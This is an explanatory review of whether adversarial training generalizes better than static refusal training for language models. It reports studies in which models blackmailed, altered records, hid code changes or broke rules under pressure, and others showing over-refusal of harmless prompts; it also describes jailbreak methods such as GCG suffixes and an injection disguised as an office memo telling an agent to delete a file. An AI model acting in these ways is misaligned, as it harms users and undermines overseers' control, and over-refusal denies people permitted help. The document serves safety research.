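# Does adversarial training under realistic pressure generalize better than static refusal training?

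## What the two kinds of training are and what “generalize better” means

Developers use two broad kinds of training to teach AI chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions for making a weapon. Static refusal training uses a set of prompts that the developer fixes before training starts. Adversarial training uses inputs that an attacker, human or automated, has found by searching for ways to make a model fail. Deployed models face tactics that were not in any training set, so it is useful to compare how well each kind of training works against tactics the model has never seen.

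Most of those tactics are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection targets agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, hoping to divert it from its user's task.

### How a model learns to refuse

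A language model starts out as a predictor of text and has no particular habit of refusing. Developers first teach it through supervised fine-tuning. They collect pairs of a prompt *x* and a good answer *y*, and adjust the model to give the good answer a higher probability. Training minimizes the average of −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), where π is the probability the model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Most pairs show an ordinary request and a useful answer, and some show a harmful request and a polite refusal. Few refusals are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the trained model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a larger share, with 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and 16,000 harmless ones.

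The second stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and something scores them. *RISA* (2026) traces the standard version to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People ranked outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and training then favoured answers that the second model scored highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring model.

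Developers can also use a grader that applies a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader gives a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *r* = *h* · *s*. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a safe refusal that offers a real alternative gets more than a bare refusal.

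This scheme is meant to address a weakness of refusal training, which had taught models to judge the prompt, even though prompts are easy to reword. For example, when OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same figures on setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely, it answered the one written in dry engineering language and refused the one that began by asking how to do it.

Training can be static even when it uses reinforcement learning, because the prompts can stay the same while the model's answers change. Those fixed prompts can be naive requests or jailbreaks that somebody collected earlier. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks as its baseline and describes it as similar to standard safety training.

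### What adversarial training changes

In adversarial training, the prompts change along with the model. An attacker rewrites a harmful request, the model answers, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the answer is harmful. The trainer pairs the attacks that worked with the answers the model should have given and retrains the model on them. The attacker then targets the new version. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the standard formulation, a min-max objective in which an inner step searches for the worst input and an outer step adjusts the model to handle it.

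This loop can run slowly or quickly. At the slow end, a company recruits red teamers, people who probe a system for failures, and uses their findings when developing the next model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) covers both human and automated red teaming, and notes that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that didn't work. Self-play, at the fast end, trains attacker and defender together so that each faces the other's latest version. Liu and colleagues have a single model play both roles.

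Some training falls between the two kinds. A developer might run an attack once, save the prompts that succeeded, and train on them. The prompts came from an attack, but they stay fixed as the model changes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put three published defences in roughly this class (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) and broke all of them. They argue that training gives real robustness only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covers. So when a study reports results for "adversarial training", it matters whether it kept searching for new attacks during training or used a fixed set.

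### Adaptation, variety and realism

“Adversarial training under realistic pressure” combines three properties that can vary separately. The first is whether the attacker adapts its attempts to the defended model's behaviour. The second is how many attack families the attacker uses, meaning groups of attacks that share a method, such as role-play framing or iterative rewriting. The third is how closely the pressure resembles what a deployed model would face.

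An attacker can adapt very well and still be narrow and unrealistic. For example, the GCG attack uses the model's own gradients to find a short suffix that makes it comply. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries per step, to optimize 20 tokens. The suffix typically looks like gibberish. *CHASE* (2026) points out that R2D2, a well-known adversarial training method, uses GCG for both training and testing.

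Attacks written in ordinary language aren't necessarily varied either. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same one of 35 listed tactics. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Variety without adaptation is what a library of saved jailbreaks offers: many families, none of which reacts to the model in training.

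High-pressure scenarios can also be static, meaning they are fixed in advance like a list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* placed models in fictional companies, gave them a goal, and closed off the ethical ways of reaching it. The models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail. Constructed situations like these, which tempt a model to misbehave, are called honeypot scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated a large fixed set of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Averaged over three honeypot tests, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts with better ethical reasoning in the answers reduced it to about 3%, but training on scenarios this similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated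 audits.

All three properties can occur together, as in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which trained an automated attacker by self-play across many simulated tool-using tasks.

"Realistic pressure" is ambiguous because pressure takes quite different forms. GCG uses optimized wording, searching through possible texts for one that makes the model comply. Social pressure comes from a person who tries to persuade the model, insists or deceives it, for instance by claiming to be a nurse or by asking for the tenth time. Situational pressure comes from circumstances, such as a blocked goal, a deadline or a threat of replacement, that make breaking a rule useful to an agent.

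*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 test scenarios built around situational pressure. The agent has a permitted tool and a forbidden one, both supposedly able to complete the task, but the permitted tool returns an error every time. The agent then receives increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior senders, which adds some social pressure. The scenarios cover six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, a chance to gain power, self-preservation, and evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it is probably being tested). *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses similar dead ends, including one in which the system confirms that no permitted option meets the deadline.

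Sehwag and colleagues treat the agent itself as the possible source of harm in these scenarios, and nobody is attacking it. A model that has only learned to spot hostile text would therefore find none. It is also unclear what an “adaptive attacker” would be here. The nearest equivalent is a generator that keeps rewriting the situation until the agent gives in, which a fixed set of scenarios does not provide.

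Optimized wording can look ordinary. Nasr and colleagues print one successful injection that reads like an office memo to the agent about a company policy that requires deleting a temporary tracking file whenever someone reschedules a meeting.

### Four steps away from the training data

“Generalizes” can mean at least four things, and papers often report one of them as though it settled the rest.

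The most limited form of generalization is to new requests under a known attack. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) split 200 harmful requests in half, trained models on disguised versions of one half and tested them on the other. Against fixed attacks, the better of their two methods kept attack success rates at 4% or below on four of five models. This is useful, but a model could achieve it by learning to recognize the disguise.

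Generalizing to a new attack family is harder. Testing for it requires a held-out attack family, which the developers keep out of training and use only for testing. *CHASE* argues that earlier adversarial training work mostly skipped this and tested on the same family it had trained on. Good results on that kind of test would be evidence about the first step only.

The next attacker adapts to the model after its training has ended. It proposes prompts, scores the responses, keeps what works and tries again. Nasr and colleagues ran attacks like this against 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack.

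Testing on fixed attacks can also rank two defences in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to ignore injected instructions, one that supervises its outputs (BCT) and one that supervises its internal activations (ACT). With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better on the fixed injections in a benchmark called AlpacaFarm, where 27.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39.3% for ACT. ACT did better when an attacker was trained against each defended model, with 37.0% of attacks succeeding, compared with 57.4% for BCT. Both methods used the same fixed training data, so the study doesn't compare static with adversarial training, but it shows why such a comparison needs to include an attacker trained against each defended model.

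The fourth step is to a new kind of situation. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail seen in Claude 4 models largely to a gap between the situations used in training and those the models later faced. Nearly all of the harmlessness training had been ordinary chat, which was enough when people mostly chatted with the models but did not carry over to agents with tools and goals. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that, after much progress on the original blackmail tests, some agents in other simulated workplaces still altered records or hid a code change.

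Reaching one of these steps doesn't necessarily mean reaching those below it. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on fixed chat transcripts in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. On the honeypot tests, training on about 3 million tokens of these transcripts worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The static dataset generalized to a new kind of situation without any attacker involved, but this result doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

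### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this usually means the share of attack *goals* met, not the share of attempts that succeed, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. One paper they examine reported 89% for its own method, counting a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, and 31% for GCG, based on one response. With *K* independent tries and a chance *p* each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful prompts, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An attack success rate should therefore be reported as either per attempt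 or per goal, with the number of attempts allowed for each goal.

The judge adds its own error. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, the measured rates can still be 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. This is a concern when comparing training methods, since different training may well produce different styles of refusing.

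Attack success rates also don't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0% at all four steps, but it has not generalized, because generalizing means correctly telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the inputs are unfamiliar.

Adversarial training can push a model toward refusing harmless prompts, because so many of its examples are harmful prompts that look innocent. Liu and colleagues tested one adversarial method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but compliance with the harmless prompts in a test called XSTest fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The defender in *CHASE* refused over 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language but still answered most harmless factual ones.

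One remedy for over-refusal is to count it as a loss for the defender. In Liu and colleagues' self-play game, the attacker also receives harmless requests, rewrites them to look suspicious, and wins if the defender refuses them.

### Average case and worst case

The same model can look very different on a benchmark than it does against an attacker. To see why, suppose a model faces three tactics, and a benchmark includes them in unequal shares.

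| Tactic | Share of benchmark | Model resists | Model fails | Contribution to benchmark failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 99% | 1% | 0.80 points |
| B | 15% | 95% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| C | 5% | 20% | 80% | 4.00 points |
| All | 100% | | | 5.55% |

The benchmark's failure rate is 5.55%. An attacker who is free to choose will use C every time and succeed 80% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know about C in advance, because trying each tactic once works 81% of the time if the tries are independent (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.20).

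A second model might fail 6% of the time on every tactic. It would rank slightly below the first on the benchmark, but an attacker's best chance of success on a single try would be 6%.

The same numbers also illustrate the basic argument for adversarial training. In a fixed training set with the benchmark's proportions, 80% of the examples use a tactic the model already handles. Even perfect resistance to A and B would only lower the benchmark figure to 4%, and the attacker's figure would stay at 80%. An attacker inside the training loop would shift the training towards C, but this helps only if the attacker finds C and there is no tactic D missing from both the attacker's repertoire and the benchmark.

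Shah and colleagues report a real case much like this. After BCT training, AlpacaFarm's fixed injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 2.5% of the time. They then trained an attacker against that model over roughly 19,200 practice attempts and gave it eight tries at each of 108 new examples. It succeeded at least once on 94.4% of them, compared with 96.3% for the model with no defence. Some of the increase from 2.5% comes from counting any success in eight tries instead of single tries, but most does not, because eight independent tries with a 2.5% chance each would succeed at least once only about 18% of the time.

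## What theory predicts

In theory, adversarial training protects a model against the worst attack the training search can find, while static refusal training makes failures rare on average. How much adversarial training helps against unfamiliar tactics depends on the range of attacks the search covers and on what the model learns from those attacks.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer to a prompt *x* gets further from the desired answer *y*. θ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts. Static training minimizes the average loss:

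minimize over θ: E[ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) ]

E is the average over a distribution *D* of prompts and desired answers. A developer can't observe all of *D*, so they use the average over a training set instead.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard min-max form, working with image classifiers:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

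Here δ is a change the attacker makes to the input, and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search, and the outer minimum represents training. For images, *S* might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount. For text, it might contain every 20-token suffix, with *x* + δ meaning the prompt followed by the suffix.

In the three-tactic example from the previous section, static training is meant to lower the average failure rate of 5.55%, and adversarial training is meant to lower the 80% failure rate on the worst tactic.

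If the worst-case loss is close to zero, none of the changes in *S* will make the model fail. But the objective doesn't cover changes outside *S*, so the model could respond to those in any way.

The protection also depends on how well trainers search for attacks, because they usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly. A weak search can make a model look safe when a stronger one would break it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept finding similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attackers wouldn't do much better. That is reassuring about small pixel changes, but less so about reworded requests, where a person can change every token.

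With language models, the inner and outer steps often use different losses. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the attacker looks for a suffix that makes one particular harmful answer likely, such as one beginning "Sure, here is". The trainer then makes a refusal more likely after that suffix. This search could miss a suffix that produces a harmful answer with a different opening.

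Protection can extend beyond *S* under some conditions. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) divides a classifier into a part that computes features of the input and a part that uses them to decide. Training against one attack carries over to another if the first attack barely changes the features and there is a limit on how much more the new attack can change them. Such a limit is plausible when both attacks make small pixel changes, but it is harder to see why one would exist when the first attack is a gibberish suffix and the second is a role-play story.

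### A guarantee from game theory

Liu and colleagues prove a more ambitious result that covers every possible prompt. In the theoretical version of their self-play game, a reward model scores each exchange between attacker and defender. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer scores from 0 to 1, depending on how useful it is. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

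A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Liu and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at equilibrium, but some prompt *p* gets an unsafe answer.

1. The attacker could send *p* every time, which would make the average score −1.
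2. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the average score must already be −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything. A bare refusal is safe but useless and scores 0, so the average score would rise to at least 0.
4. The defender can therefore gain by switching, which means that the players were not at equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender has one fixed answer to each prompt, but a language model's answers are partly random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that Liu and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only in expectation. For example, a defender might answer some prompt perfectly half the time, scoring 1, and unsafely the other half, scoring −1. Its average score is 0, which is high enough for the theorem. This can happen even at equilibrium, if the attacker never sends that prompt and already holds the score at 0 with other prompts.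 The defender then gains nothing by improving its answers to that prompt, and the attacker gains nothing by switching to it.

Wen and colleagues get a stronger result by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback exists for each prompt, every answer the defender might give is then safe. Requiring the best answer to every prompt comes close to assuming the conclusion, because training directly improves answers only to the prompts it includes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turns.

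### Whether the premises hold

Liu and colleagues prove a property of the equilibrium, but state that they don't prove training reaches it. There are general reasons to doubt that it does. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) covers games in which the payoff is an irregular function of both players' parameters, as it is with neural networks. An exact min-max solution may not exist, and checking whether one does is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions, where neither player gains much from a small change, do exist, but Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding them is PPAD-hard, even when neither player's choice restricts the other's options. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find it.

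Ordinary training lowers a single loss, but adversarial training has two opponents and no single quantity that keeps falling, so the players can go in circles. For example, an attacker might return to an old attack once the defender has stopped guarding against it. These are worst-case results, and a particular training run may well settle. Even then, it may not be at equilibrium, because the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks while some still exist.

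The theorem also needs a correct judge, because it defines a “safe” answer as one that the reward model scores at 0 or above. If the reward model mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one, that answer scores above 0 and beats a refusal, so training pushes the defender towards it. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are unreliable at giving absolute scores, so they have the judge pick the better of two answers.

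They also think the game should not be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Their attacker wins only by getting the defender to answer a harmful request or deflect a harmless one.

In the proof, the attacker can switch to any prompt, but in practice it is a language model that rewrites requests from a list and produces only a small part of what people could type. Liu and colleagues' self-play attacker effectively used only 4.6 of the 35 tactics on their list. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model often refused to write attacks, so they first had to train it on 20 rewriting strategies. The theorem doesn't cover prompts the attacker can't produce, just as the min-max objective doesn't cover attacks outside the set *S*.

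The last difficulty is that Liu and colleagues add rewards in practice that are not in the theorem. They penalize over-refusal, reward both players for following a set format, and reward the attacker for keeping the original request's intent. They argue that the theorem still applies if these additions are treated as constraints on the players, which require that the attacker remain able to produce harmless prompts and that the defender not refuse them.

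However, both strategies in the proof break these constraints. An attacker that sends the same harmful prompt every time produces no harmless ones, and a defender that refuses everything refuses harmless prompts too. Repairing the proof would require a fallback defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers the others safely. Such a defender must already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones under any disguise, which is the ability training is supposed to create.

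Paulus and colleagues' analysis also makes it less clear what an adaptive attacker contributes. In the idealized case, the defender can store a separate answer for each prompt, as in a lookup table. Its best answer to a prompt then doesn't depend on which attacker sent it, so any process that eventually covered every prompt would produce the same defender. The case for an adaptive attacker is therefore that training can cover only a tiny share of possible prompts, and such an attacker can choose ones on which the model currently fails. The equilibrium theorems don't address whether the model then generalizes to the remaining prompts.

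### The robust generalization gap

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish between two versions of the min-max loss. The empirical robust risk is the average worst-case loss over the training set. The population robust risk is the same average over every input the model might receive. The difference between them is the robust generalization gap. Hu and colleagues use this gap to explain why a model that resists a carefully optimized attack string may still answer the same harmful request when it is written in the past tense or in another language.

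In theory, two kinds of error can keep adversarial training from generalizing. Optimization error arises when the search for attacks misses the worst change to a training example. Approximation error arises when the training examples don't represent what people actually write. An adaptive attacker mainly reduces optimization error, whereas more varied and realistic prompts reduce approximation error. If the training examples lack past-tense requests, for instance, searching harder around those examples would not supply them.

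To argue for their own method, distributional adversarial training, Hu and colleagues also give a bound that supports using realistic attacks. Suppose a generator supplies the training prompts and, for a typical harmful answer, the probability it gives to any set of prompts is within ε of the true probability. The robust risk on generated prompts is then within 2*M*ε of the true robust risk, where *M* is the largest possible loss. With losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. The bound is only useful if the generated prompts resemble the ones people send, which is hard to check for attacks nobody has tried yet.

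Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that the gap can be large even in very simple problems. Their example has two classes of points in *d* dimensions, each forming a round cloud. In every coordinate, the centre of a cloud is typically about 1 away from zero, and the noise is of order *d*^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows to about ε²√*d* (√*d* is 100 in 10,000 dimensions), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

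A classifier built from one example has a lot of noise in each coordinate. On ordinary data, the noise mostly cancels out across thousands of coordinates. But an attacker can push all the coordinates in the damaging direction at once, so the effects add up. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

A similar gap appeared when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Under attack, the network classified almost all its training images correctly but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new images correctly.

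The lower bound in the cloud example applies to any learning algorithm, including one that generates unlimited attacks from the same examples. By analogy, a thousand disguises for one harmful request can't fully replace a thousand different requests. The bound also holds without an adaptive attacker, since a single fixed shift for each class is enough to prove it. A change in how people usually phrase requests could in principle do the same damage.

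Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes small shifts, so robustness no longer requires extra examples. Pretraining might have a similar effect if it leads language models to represent many wordings of a request in nearly the same way. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, and it would have to be shown for each model.

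Two later papers qualify the claim that robustness requires more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust risk into accuracy and stability, meaning whether predictions stay the same under attack. Measuring stability requires no labels, so much of the extra data can be unlabelled. Adversarially trained models usually make more errors than standard ones on unattacked inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that more data can widen this gap before narrowing it. If refusal training behaves the same way, collecting more examples would not reliably fix over-refusal.

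### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Fu and colleagues study one kind of generalization, across adversarial suffixes of different lengths. Their theory uses a linear transformer, a simplified one-layer model that receives *N* worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer for a new input. The attacker adds *M* more examples and shifts each of their inputs by a limited amount to spoil the prediction. These extra examples stand in for a jailbreak suffix of *M* tokens.

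After adversarial training with suffixes of length *M*_train, the error against suffixes of length *M*_test is at most of the order of

*d* + *d*²/*N* + *N*² · *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴

where *d* is the number of dimensions in each input. The last term equals *N*² times the fourth power of the ratio √*M*_test / *M*_train. If the attacker's suffixes become four times as long, training suffixes need to be only twice as long to keep the ratio the same.

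| Training suffix | Attack suffix | Ratio | Ratio to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.79 | 10.24 |

The numbers in the last column aren't failure rates, because the bound leaves out constants and the table leaves out the factor *N*². The first two terms of the bound don't depend on suffix length, so lengthening the training suffixes can't reduce the bound to zero. The simplified bound also assumes that suffixes aren't much longer than the original prompt.

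Fu and colleagues then trained five open language models against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. They measured the share of 100 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. For GCG attacks, this share rose with the ratio, with correlations above 0.7 for all five models. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30%, even for 120-token attacks.

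The pattern was weaker for other attacks. With GCQ, another suffix search method, the correlation was about 0.7 for some models but zero for Llama 3 8B. PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language, succeeded on 84% of requests against the original Vicuna 7B. That fell to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes, so longer suffixes did not help further. Training with 20-token suffixes also reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which hides requests inside nested stories, to zero on both models tested. Some protection clearly reaches other attack families, but we can't predict which ones from the length ratio.

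*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a related bound for training that perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Larger perturbations in training lower the main term of the bound, and longer suffixes at test time raise it. The bound again covers stronger or weaker versions of one kind of attack, not a new persuasive strategy.

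### Surface cues or harmful intent

A model that resists every attack in training might have learned to recognize harmful requests however they are worded, or only to recognize the attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second outcome is likely when a surface feature, such as a word or a position in the prompt, predicts which training examples are attacks much better than the intent does. The model can then minimize its loss by relying on that feature.

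They found signs of this in StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train models on fixed sets of prompt injections. When they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, it refused 4% of the second questions. Injections usually come late in a prompt, which would explain the difference. Some of these refusals may be intended, since a second question looks rather like an injected instruction. In a cleaner test, they added words common in attacks, such as “sudo” or “override”, to harmless prompts. A single such word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms had no such effect.

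Training against an attacker should make the model rely less on such cues, because the attacker can remove them from harmful prompts or add them to harmless ones, if the training includes any. But it won't reduce reliance on a cue that all the attacker's harmful prompts share. Adversarial training with a repetitive attacker could therefore produce a model that is very good at spotting that attacker's harmful prompts but poor at spotting others.

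The opposite prediction is that static training may be enough. *HARC* (2026) reports that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions in their internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harmfulness signal is present. If a model still represents a disguised request as harmful, training only has to connect that signal to refusal, and a modest fixed dataset might be enough to teach that. Anthropic's success with fixed advice transcripts, described in the previous section, at least shows that training on a static dataset can sometimes generalize to very different situations.

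There is evidence against relying on such a signal. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that detect malicious requests from a model's internal activations. Their accuracy was over 98% on data similar to their training data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. This doesn't prove that models lack a general representation of harm, because the probes may have learned surface patterns even though a better signal was available. But refusal training on a narrow dataset could also teach a model to rely on surface patterns.

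To separate the two predictions, researchers would need to vary the cue and the intent independently. They could train one model on fixed prompts and another against an adaptive attacker, using the same underlying requests and the same amount of training. They would then test both models on harmful requests from a held-out attack family that lacks the familiar cues, and on harmless requests that contain them.

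| What the model relies on | Harmful request without familiar cues | Harmless request with familiar cues |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful intent | Refuses | Answers |

Both tests are needed to rule out blanket refusal. If the statically trained model matched the bottom row as well as the adversarially trained one, the attacker would have added little. If only the adversarially trained model matched it, that would be good evidence that the attacker had removed the cues.

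Internal measurements could help explain why a jailbreak succeeds. Researchers could check whether the harmfulness signal is still present, using a probe they have already shown to work on that attack family. If the signal is strong, the model has recognized the harm without refusing, and more training on fixed prompts might fix that. If the signal is missing, the model probably needs examples that teach it to recognize harm in that form, and training against an attacker that never produces them won't help.

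## Earlier evidence from image classifiers, Go programs and a text filter

Much of the older evidence on adversarial training comes from image classifiers, programs that play the board game Go, and a filter for violent text. The training usually made attacks seen in training much less effective, but it only partly protected against new ones.

### Image classifiers

Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give it the wrong label. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers to resist such changes, using projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner search of the min-max objective. PGD starts from a random small change δ and updates it repeatedly:

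δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇*L*), −ε, ε)

The sign of the gradient ∇*L* shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss and cuts back any change larger than the limit ε. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label. Each attack targets the current version of the network, so the attacker adapts throughout training.

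On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under a 20-step attack, their network classified 45.8% of test images correctly, about the same as in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under attack. An ordinary network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under an attack with only one step.

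These results depended on a strong training attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack and a large limit, the network learned to handle the narrow set of changes that attack produced but had no resistance to PGD. On MNIST, accuracy also collapsed once the changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

Even against a familiar attack, more training can make a network less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked accuracy on attacked test images. This accuracy peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The network wasn't memorizing a fixed list of attacks, since PGD generates new ones at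 every step, but it was training on the same underlying images throughout.

Stopping training early was enough for ordinary PGD training to match TRADES, a newer method that had reached 56.6% accuracy under attack in its original paper. However, Rice and colleagues used test results to choose the stopping point, which somewhat inflates their accuracy figure.

### Other kinds of image change

All the attacks so far make small changes to every pixel. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested whether the protection extends to an attacker who can also make another kind of change, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They let the attacker choose between two kinds of change for each CIFAR-10 image and counted the image as correct only if the network resisted both.

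| What the attacker may do | Accuracy after training on small changes to every pixel | Accuracy after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel slightly | 71.0% | |
| Change every pixel slightly, or a few pixels a lot | 16.4% | 61.1% |
| Change every pixel slightly, or rotate and shift the image | 8.7% | 65.7% |

Training against one kind of change therefore left the network vulnerable to the other, and training against both closed most of the gap. But when Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation and shift with a weaker pixel change, which the network had not seen together in training, accuracy fell again, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

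Tramèr and Boneh also prove that it can be impossible for one classifier to resist two kinds of change to its input. In their example, an input has one strong feature that usually matches the correct label and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. An attacker who can change every feature a little can reverse all the weak ones, so the classifier should rely on the strong feature. But it should rely on the weak features if the attacker can instead make one large change, which is enough to flip the strong one. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two labels. They caution that real data is much more complicated than this example.

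Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST results show how passing a weak test can be mistaken for generalization. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network also resisted attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network the same way and found that it resisted such attacks only when they followed gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so small changes to a black pixel didn't affect the loss and gradient-based attacks had no direction to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

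In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks on six image attacks that they recommend keeping out of training, including artificial fog, snow and warping. They scored each network relative to networks trained against the same attack, so a score of 100 means it did roughly as well as they did. The table shows the scores of networks trained with increasingly large changes to every pixel.

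| Largest change allowed in training | Score on the training attack | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
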